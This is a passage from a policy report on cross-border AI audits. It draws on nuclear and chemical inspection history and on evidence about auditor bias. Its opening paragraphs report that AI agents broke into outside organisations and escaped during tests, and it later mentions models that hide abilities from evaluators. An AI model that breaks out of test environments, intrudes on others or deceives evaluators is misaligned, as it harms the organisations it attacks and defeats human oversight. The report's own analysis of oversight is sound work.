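American companies have received requests for information from EU regulators. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). In November the Commission asked both for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the Union (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter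 #115*, 2026).

The Commission has not publicly used its power to evaluate a model, perhaps partly because it is short of staff. In July, McNeil (2026) described an enforcement team of 38 people in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. In November, an open letter from civil-society groups and researchers, summarised by Uuk, urged EU leaders to move from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also complained that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the means to check claims about computing power and test results.

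Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission can examine a released model but not the stage at which these problems arose. However, under a recital in the Act, developers of the riskiest models should manage those risks throughout a model's life. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, so a court may eventually have to decide.

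The American government has so far responded through trade policy. On 24 July, nine days before the AI powers took effect, President Trump announced a trade investigation of the Union. Lim (2026), in *Trump launches trade investigation into EU after Google fine*, reports that the trigger was a $1 billion fine over Google's search engine, so the AI Act was not the cause. But the investigation is a recent example of what may follow if the Commission fines an American AI company. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for a Washington think tank, argues that the Act burdens American firms and helps China compete with them. No known American order has forbidden a company to answer the AI Office.

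If Commerce repeated its June letter while the AI Office was demanding access to the same model, the developer would face a European fine for refusing and American penalties for complying. The only reason this conflict did not arise in 2026 is that Commerce had lifted its controls a month before the European powers began. University of Surrey researchers, responding to the June order, recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of leaving them to commercial contracts. Such an agreement would have to cover evaluators by name or by type, because guaranteeing access for ordinary customers would not entitle anyone to see a model's weights.

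### What the auditor's own government can demand

A host state may have an honest reason to refuse a foreign auditor access, because the auditor's home state may later try to obtain whatever the auditor sees.

Chinese law states the duty to help state intelligence most broadly. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law also requires the agencies to respect rights and lawful interests, and the Chinese government denies that it obliges companies to break other countries' laws. It is hard to establish from outside whether those limits hold, because no company is known to have contested such a demand in a Chinese court. Because the duty applies to every citizen, its terms also cover a Chinese national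 working for a London auditor.

American powers are more specific, and courts play a larger role. A grand jury can subpoena an audit firm's papers, and the firm can ask a judge to quash the subpoena. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a communications or cloud provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data it controls, even data stored abroad. An auditor is not usually such a provider, but the company storing its notes probably is. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other businesses with access to communications equipment, and critics feared the new definition could cover ordinary firms.

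Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows ministers to issue technical capability notices, which require a telecommunications operator to remain able to hand over data, for instance by removing its own encryption. A judicial commissioner must approve each notice, and the government needs a separate warrant to obtain the data. An audit firm would rarely count as an operator, though its email or storage supplier could. The notices are usually secret. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after press reports that it had received one.

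No state is publicly known to have used these powers to get an AI auditor's material. But many of these orders forbid recipients to disclose them, so the lack of known cases offers little reassurance. A cautious host state will judge the risk by what the law permits.

The usual remedy is to limit the material an auditor holds and could be made to hand over. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain material only to part of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. An auditor who leaves the files with the company can hand over only notes and memories, but also has no copy of the evidence to produce if the company later disputes a finding.

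### Computers in a third country

Many developers rent computers outside their own country, which adds the host country's laws to those that already apply. Suppose an American company keeps a model's weights in a data centre in the Gulf and hires a British auditor. If Commerce has put the model under a licence requirement, sending the weights to the Gulf is an export. Showing them to a British citizen there is another export, which the regulations call a "deemed reexport". Commerce's June letter to Anthropic covered reexports as well as exports. The Gulf state controls the auditor's visa and entry to the building, so either government can stop the visit. If an American cloud company runs the site, the CLOUD Act also gives American investigators a way to obtain records held there.

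If a Chinese developer moved its computers to a data centre in Malaysia, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law would not stop the data centre from giving machine logs to a foreign regulator, because the article concerns data stored in China. But the developer's engineers and internal documents would still be in China, under its secrecy laws. The Data Security Law also claims jurisdiction over data handling abroad that harms China's national security, which could deter the developer from cooperating even where Malaysian law required it.

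A third country that hosts only the computers can also give auditors access that the developer's own government would refuse. It could order the operator to let auditors in and demand records of electricity use, chip numbers and rental hours. Auditors could use these records to look for undeclared training runs, but the records would reveal little about the model if the developer encrypts its weights, and nothing about how the company decides on a release. No such country is known to have blocked or forced an AI audit.

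## Who picks the inspectors and whom they serve: nuclear and chemical inspection

A state that admits foreign auditors may still want to choose them. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. They mostly check states, and they work for international bodies whose members often include both the inspected state and its enemies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, has the longest record. The clearest cases of interference by a powerful member come from two United Nations commissions that inspected Iraq and from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

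### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Each state signs its own agreement with the agency, and most follow one model. Iran's agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), is typical. It requires Iran to keep accounts of its material, report changes and describe the facilities that hold it. The agency takes its own measurements to check the accounts.

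Inspectors draw up a balance for each plant, or part of a plant, over a set period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should hold 550 kg. If inspectors measure 548 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because instruments err and material sticks inside pipes, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has to state how accurate its figures are. It treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant handling eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, or enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to help them notice if anyone moves material between visits.

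In March 2022, Iran dissolved a declared batch of about 300 kg of natural uranium. Inspectors measured less uranium than Iran had declared, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran accepted the shortfall, but its revised accounts did not satisfy the agency.

This kind of checking works only on material that the state has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site.

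The agency's members responded with several reforms. From 1992 they asked each state to submit the design of a new facility as soon as it decided to build one. Previously, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 they approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its basic agreement. A state that signs must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

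The agency also began to judge each state as a whole, which it calls the state-level approach. Its analysts work out how each state could get material for a bomb and direct inspections to those routes. They combine the state's nuclear material accounts with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and intelligence from other governments. An analyst working this way might have noticed Iraq's programme. But the approach relies more on judgement than bookkeeping does, and Russia, among others, objected in the 2010s that it could let politics and foreign intelligence into a technical process.

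The annual conclusion that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws about a state depends on what the state has agreed to. With the Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Without it, the conclusion covers only declared material. Iran provisionally applied the protocol for some years but stopped in February 2021.

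### The rules that protect inspectors and the rules that protect states

The IAEA chooses its inspectors, but the state has to accept them. Under Article 9 of Iran's agreement, which follows the IAEA's model text, Iran must consent to each inspector the agency designates. Iran can object when the agency proposes someone or at any later time, and the article does not require a reason. The agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General refers the matter to the agency's Board of Governors "with a view to its taking appropriate action". The Additional Protocol limits the initial delay by treating a state that does not object within three months as having accepted the inspector.

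The veto over inspectors probably made the agreements easier to sign. Few governments would open their most sensitive plants to an international body's inspectors if they could not refuse one they believed to be a spy. But a state can also use the veto to reject an inspector for being too effective.

Once in the country, IAEA inspectors have immunity from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any outside source, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Governments can still lend the agency specialists whose salaries they continue to pay, and some do.

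The confidentiality rules mainly protect the state. Under Article 5, the agency may pass specific information only to its Board and to staff who need it. It may publish summaries of nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The agency's quarterly reports on Iran go to the Board as restricted documents, and the Board decides whether to release them, but journalists usually obtain them first. In a 2014 complaint carried by IRNA, the state news agency, Iran argued that one of these reports contained technical details that the agency should have kept secret.

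The inspected state does not pay the agency a fee. Under Article 15, each side bears its own costs, and the agency pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. Members fund the agency, and the United States has long paid about a quarter of the regular budget. Members can also give voluntarily, often for particular work. By Iran's count, the agency spent €22.6 million from its regular budget on Iran in 2024 and another €4.3 million from voluntary contributions, so about 16 per cent of the total came from donors who could have withheld it.

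The Board, made up of 35 governments, oversees the staff. Inspectors gather evidence and the Director General reports it to the Board, which decides whether a state has broken its agreement and whether to refer the case to the UN Security Council. The inspectors may be independent, but the governments that act on their findings have their own interests.

### Iran's use of the veto

Iran has used its right to refuse inspectors several times, usually after a decision it disliked. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 inspectors. In June 2010, shortly after another round of sanctions, it barred two more and accused them of writing a false report about equipment missing from a Tehran laboratory. The agency stood by the report. That September, its Director General, Yukiya Amano, told the Board that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors who knew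 its facilities were hampering inspections.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designation of a larger group of inspectors. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, who had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He conceded that the agreement formally permitted this but called it disproportionate and unprecedented. "Unprecedented" is debatable given the expulsions of 2007, though the agency could reasonably answer that losing these specialists did more damage.

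Accounts of the inspectors' nationalities differ slightly. DW's *EU calls on Iran for immediate return of nuclear inspectors* (2023) cites Iranian media and a Western diplomat as saying that there were eight inspectors, all French or German. In an AFP report carried by VOA, a diplomat also gave the number as eight but said French and German nationals were "among them". Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, reportedly said the inspectors came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors", which would fit if Britain were the third. The International Atomic Energy Agency has not published their nationalities.

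Eslami's explanation matters more than the exact count. A state may have grounds to distrust an individual inspector, but Iran gave the conduct of the inspectors' governments as its reason. The agency's November 2023 report called this link "extreme and unjustified", because it made technical work depend on what other members said about Iran. Eslami had also accused the inspectors themselves of political agendas, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, but he gave no public evidence.

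Iran later defended the removals in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It counted 125 inspectors in the IAEA's Iran office at the end of 2024 and argued that removing a few Europeans could hardly have impaired the agency's work. It added that Iran could not be expected to trust inspectors from those states, but was willing to accept new ones. The headcount is a fair point, but the agency's complaint was about expertise, and a hundred inspectors who can check seals may not replace one who knows how a centrifuge hall can conceal higher enrichment.

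The agreement's remedy did little. In October 2023 Grossi wrote to Eslami that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, the condition for taking the matter to the Board. Eslami replied that the claim had no legal basis and that he was "exploring possibilities" to address the request. The Board passed no resolution on Iran that November. In June 2024, nine months after the withdrawals, it asked Iran to reverse them, but Iran did not.

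### What the agency can say after losing access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had stopped inspections and withdrawn its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required the country's Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. Grossi replied that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

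The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its 4 June report to the Board, describes what followed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran terminated that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran's programme. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant at the start of June, but during the reporting period Iran gave them neither access to its other declared facilities nor information about those facilities.

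The International Atomic Energy Agency's latest figures for Iran's stockpile are for 13 June 2025, when it estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. That included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent usual in weapons. At 60 per cent, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten times the quantity the agency associates with one bomb. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this 60 per cent material before the war. In June 2026 the agency reported that it could provide no information on the stockpile's current "size, composition or whereabouts". Satellite images showed vehicles coming and going around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but not what they carried.

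A settlement looked possible for a few weeks. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June that Iran and the United States had signed a memorandum on principles for ending the war, and that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. By September, Iran's mission in Vienna was calling demands for unconditional compliance "meaningless" in the circumstances, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

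The latest report went to the Board on 13 November 2026. According to the Associated Press account, carried by Naharnet as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, but reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to safeguards once conditions allowed. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" and said it was ready to return at short notice.

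The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was especially worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

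At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented inspections from resuming. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were again at Bushehr.

The agency has remained free throughout to report that it cannot verify. Iran could bar the inspectors but could not make them report a reassuring conclusion, and every government on the Board knows which figures are out of date. This freedom is valuable because an auditor who must either approve or keep quiet can mislead by keeping quiet. However, it has not reopened any of the bombed sites to inspection. Governments that want to negotiate and those that want to bomb can also both cite "we cannot verify", because the finding does not settle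 what to do next.

### Iran's case against the agency

Iran made its fullest case that the IAEA has served Western governments in a 2025 communication to the agency's members. Iran argues that the agency built its accusations on documents and photographs from Israel, an avowed enemy that has assassinated Iranian nuclear scientists. It also argues that the agency's Board had formally closed these questions in 2015, and that the United States and the three European governments reopened them for political reasons. Finally, Iran complains that the agency does nothing about Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

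Some of this is hard to deny, since the agency does use information from "third parties" and the Western governments did sponsor the resolutions. An intelligence service can also steer honest inspectors by supplying tips that influence where they look. If Israel hands over material on Iran and nobody hands over comparable material on another country, they will find more to ask about in Iran.

The agency replies that it does not take a tip as proof. It gave Iran details of its questions and asked for explanations. In 2019 and 2020 its inspectors took their own samples at three of four suspected locations and found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran says saboteurs planted the particles and has offered to share more of its evidence, but the evidence so far has not persuaded the agency. Sampling alone cannot settle who left a particle, but it removes the need to trust the source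 of the tip.

The agency has also published findings that helped Iran. Its May 2025 report found no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared, structured nuclear programme, and Iran quoted the passage with approval in its communication. Western governments would be unlikely to include that finding if they were dictating the text. As for the lack of action over Israel, the agency has no general right to inspect a state that has not accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material.

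In June 2026 the IAEA Board of Governors commended the agency's "independent and impartial" efforts, but this is weak evidence of independence because the governments Iran accuses sit on the Board. The public record supports Iran's claim that rival governments set much of the Board's agenda and supplied some of the agency's leads. It does not show that inspectors took instructions from those governments, and Iran has published no proof that the inspectors it removed in 2023 did so.

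Fear of leaks also gives Iran an argument against readmitting inspectors. In the autumn of 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran wrote to the agency that the agency must keep what it learns from being "disclosed, misused or exploited". Immunity and a duty of silence would not stop an inspector from selling what he knew, and Iran remembers that the United States used UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s.

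### Inspectors who served their own governments

In 1991 the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM needed weapons experts quickly, and most of them worked for governments, so member states lent their experts and usually kept paying their salaries. Iraq had no right to refuse individual inspectors, but in the autumn of 1997 it ordered the Americans out. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, responded by withdrawing nearly the whole team. Iraq let the Americans back within about a week, after Russian mediation.

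Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the commission to collect intelligence. In March the *Post* reported that American services had placed agents and equipment on UNSCOM's teams for about three years without telling the commission. Technicians had hidden listening devices in the stations that relayed pictures from the inspectors' monitoring cameras, and these picked up Iraqi military communications.

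UNSCOM began its own eavesdropping operation in 1996 because Iraqi security units were moving evidence ahead of the inspectors. It lacked the skill to decode the recordings, so it turned to American, British and Israeli intelligence for help. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, said that the United States then took over the operation and shared less and less of what it learned with UNSCOM. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. Butler denied knowing of any such use.

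The units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about how they hid weapons was useful against him, whatever the intentions behind collecting it. Inspections had already ended when the press reported the story. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing that struck some of those security units, and Iraq refused to let it return.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, and Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. The Council also asked for the broadest possible geographical mix. UNMOVIC paid its staff from a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, which the UN controlled, so Iraq bore the cost but had no say over salaries. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat in charge, was willing to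 receive intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return.

The new rules ended the inspectors' open dependence on their home states but could not keep intelligence services away altogether. Blix later said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home. It was also harder to recruit the best specialists without borrowing them from governments. Blix ran training courses to build a pool of inspectors well before Iraq admitted any.

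UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and carried out more than 700 inspections. The Council had let it choose its own teams, with no Iraqi veto. It reported unanswered questions about old weapons but found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its programmes. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. An American-led survey after the invasion found no stockpiles. The inspectors had been largely right, and their governments had not managed to change their findings.

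American troops gathering on Iraq's border had probably done more to get inspectors into the country than any clause in a UN resolution. But the United States was also free to ignore what the inspectors found, and it invaded anyway.

### Removing the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate

The OPCW, which enforces the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, bars its staff from taking instructions from governments, in much the same terms as the IAEA does. In 2000 its members re-elected the first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, unopposed for a term running to 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, began pressing to remove him.

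Washington accused Bustani of financial mismanagement and of acting without members' approval. He had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country. He believed the American government feared this would weaken its case for war. American officials rejected that explanation. At a special session on 22 April 2002, the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, which did not count towards the two-thirds majority.

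Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that letting members dismiss the head of such an organisation at their discretion would expose its officials to pressure and political change. It awarded him his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. By then his successor had been in office for about a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

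The ban on instructions worked insofar as Bustani did not follow any, but it did not protect him from losing his job for that. The tribunal's ruling may deter a repetition, but a remedy that arrives fifteen months later does little to penalize the offending governments. ElBaradei fared better in 2005, when the United States opposed a third term for him after he had contradicted it over Iraq. Washington dropped its objection when other members of the IAEA's Board would not go along, so his survival depended more on votes than on any rule.

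### Designation rules for an AI inspectorate

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, so its founders could still choose among the arrangements earlier inspectorates used. The table compares those arrangements on the two points that caused the most trouble.

| Inspectorate | Can the inspected state refuse an individual? | Who pays the inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, basic agreement | Yes, at any time and without giving a reason | The agency, apart from some specialists on loan |
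| IAEA, with the Additional Protocol | Yes, but three months' silence counts as consent | The same |
| OPCW | Yes, but an objection takes 30 days to work and cannot stop an inspection already announced | The organisation |
| UNSCOM | No | Mostly their home governments |
| UNMOVIC | No | The UN, from Iraqi oil revenue |

The Security Council could deny Iraq a veto over inspectors because Iraq had just lost a war. The United States and China would hardly give up theirs. The OPCW's rule looks like the strictest limit a powerful state would accept. A state can reject inspectors on the list in advance, but it can't wait to see who is coming and then reject the one person who understands the system under inspection.

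Limiting the number of inspectors a state can refuse would not be enough. Iran removed only a small part of the agency's Iran staff, but this took away much of its enrichment expertise. An AI inspectorate would be even more vulnerable, because few people can trace computing power through a data centre or tell whether a model is hiding an ability during tests. The rules should therefore set a minimum number of inspectors for each speciality. A state whose refusals took a speciality below its minimum would have to accept replacements with the same skills before the next inspection.

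Inspectors' nationality is a harder problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would exclude nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from an inspection team. In a dispute between the United States and China over AI, that rule would exclude a large share of the world's qualified people. Mixed teams would include them, and inspectors from each side could watch each other. Measuring auditors' national bias would help show whether it is large enough to justify either arrangement. Either way, the inspectorate should not let a state object to inspectors because of their government's behaviour, though the state could always find another pretext.

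When a state repeatedly refuses inspectors, the IAEA's remedy is to refer the matter to a political board, which was slow and achieved nothing in 2023. An automatic consequence would be quicker. If refusals left an AI audit without inspectors in a particular speciality, the inspectorate could lower the assurance level in its next report without anyone's permission, for example from AAL-3 to AAL-2. Governments could then make something the developer needs conditional on that level, as the United States made stock listings conditional on access to audit papers.

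UNMOVIC's rules on pay and intelligence fit AI fairly well. An AI inspectorate should employ its people directly, take tips from governments without trading information in return, and base its findings on tests it has run itself. But it would have to compete with salaries at AI companies, and if it could not, it would be tempted to borrow staff from governments, as UNSCOM did. The next best arrangement might be for the inspectorate to borrow staff openly, pay them itself, and bar them from reporting to their governments.

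Theft is also a bigger risk in AI inspection, because an inspector could copy a model's weights, whereas a nuclear inspector who learns how a centrifuge plant works cannot carry the plant away. Article 8 of Iran's safeguards agreement is a useful precedent. At Iran's request, the agency must be prepared to examine especially sensitive designs on Iranian premises, as long as they stay available for another look. A similar treaty clause for weights and source code would formalize the on-premises viewing that Brundage and colleagues suggest. Both sides also need to check the inspectors' equipment, since in Iraq the listening devices were in the monitoring system.

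The inspectorate's head should serve a single fixed term and be removed only after an independent tribunal has heard the charges. The head also needs the right to publish, without a vote of member states, a short statement of which sites, staff and records the inspectors could not reach. The IAEA's reports show that such a statement can be precise without revealing the plant's secrets.

An interruption in inspections would do more harm in AI than in nuclear inspection. Iran's enriched uranium still exists somewhere, and if inspectors return they can weigh it and perhaps reconstruct what happened. A finished training run leaves no comparable material, only logs, electricity records and the model itself, all held by the developer or the host. An AI inspectorate shut out for eighteen months, as the IAEA has been from Iran's bombed sites, might never be able to establish what happened in that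 time.

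## What payment, licensing and nationality do to an auditor's judgement

Nuclear inspectors work for an agency that the inspected state cannot close down. Most AI auditors are private firms or non-profits that work by arrangement with the company they examine, and a company that can choose its auditor can replace it the next year. Economists and psychologists have measured how this affects auditors' findings, and in one case they changed the arrangement and measured the effect. Less research exists on whether auditors favour their own country or a government that funds them, but some of it is quantitative.

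### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of factories in Gujarat, western India. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays a certified firm, which visits three times a year, samples the air and water, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator.

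On paper, the system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and low fees may explain why. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

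The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They picked about half at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
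- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both arrangements.

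Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

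The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the colleges.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it directly. So the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms signing up.

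Plants with honest auditors also cut their emissions, by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants responded to honest reports only when the regulator was likely to punish what the reports revealed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

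The study tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately, and because the researchers expected some to fail alone. Higher pay without checks, for example, would just be extra income for an auditor who made up the readings. The researchers therefore cannot say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution under the new arrangement did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus worked. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors they were checking.

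For AI, the back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again a week later. Some AI audit findings can be checked in a similar way, by rerunning a test on a stored copy of the model or recounting the computing hours in a log. A judgement about whether managers listen to their safety staff cannot be checked like this. Random assignment would also be harder, because very few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and this would apply even more to an AI company's code.

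### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that deliberate fraud is less common in company accounting than a gradual process they call moral seduction, in which honest auditors come to favour the client through a series of small steps. An auditor meets an ambiguous item and hears the client's explanation first. Because the auditor would like the explanation to be right, they accept it on less evidence than they otherwise would. The next year's audit starts from that decision, and reversing it would mean admitting that last year's approval was wrong.

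The theory rests largely on experiments in which people judged the same facts from different roles. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the rest imagined working for another company that did business with it. Those "hired" by the audited company were about 30 per cent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. No money changed hands, and the auditors had no future contract to protect.

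If bias works like this, disclosing a conflict of interest will not remove the bias, and threatening auditors with punishment will have little effect, because they do not think they are doing anything wrong. But the experiments used imaginary clients, so they leave out pressures that auditors face in practice. A real client can sue, a second reviewer checks the work, and an audit that proves wrong can ruin the firm's reputation.

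The Gujarat results also complicate the theory. Audit firms there reported differently at different plants in the same season, which they should not have been able to do if they had unconsciously adopted their clients' views. This suggests that much of the bias responds to pay and checking. Pollution readings are unusually clear-cut, though. AI audits leave more room for unconscious bias, because an evaluator may have to decide whether a model's odd behaviour was a bug or an attempt to deceive.

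Data from real audits suggest that payment and familiarity affect what auditors report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions, which an auditing company carried out for Western brands at factories in 66 countries. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did, when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less training or consisted only of men. The audits were not assigned at random, so part of the difference linked to payment may arise because brands pay to inspect factories they already suspect. But an auditor's earlier visits should make problems easier to find, so the drop in recorded violations is hard to explain unless auditors become less detached.

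Deep AI audits depend on long, close contact, and the familiarity this creates could affect an auditor's judgement. METR's evaluators had "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Apollo Research's spent four months inside OpenAI, so both groups worked alongside the people they were assessing. Moving individual evaluators between companies would reduce this familiarity, and the audit organisation would keep some of the knowledge in its notes and tools. But this needs more skilled people than most audit organisations now employ.

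### Favouring one's own country

An auditor who takes no money from a developer may still share its nationality. Two bodies of data from outside AI give an idea of how much that could matter.

Credit rating agencies grade governments on how likely they are to repay their debts. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) used grades from nine agencies based in six countries to compare how home and foreign agencies rated the same government. After allowing for economic and political conditions, it found that agencies rated their own country about one step higher than they would otherwise have done, such as AAA, the top grade, instead of AA+.

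The agencies also favoured countries that were culturally close to their own, or to which their home country's banks had lent heavily. Political alliances did not seem to drive the results. This suggests that an assessor can lean towards its own country without instruction from the government. The main objection is that there are only six home ratings to study, one for each country, so one or two unusual agencies could account for much of the effect. An agency may also know its own country better, which could justify some of its generosity.

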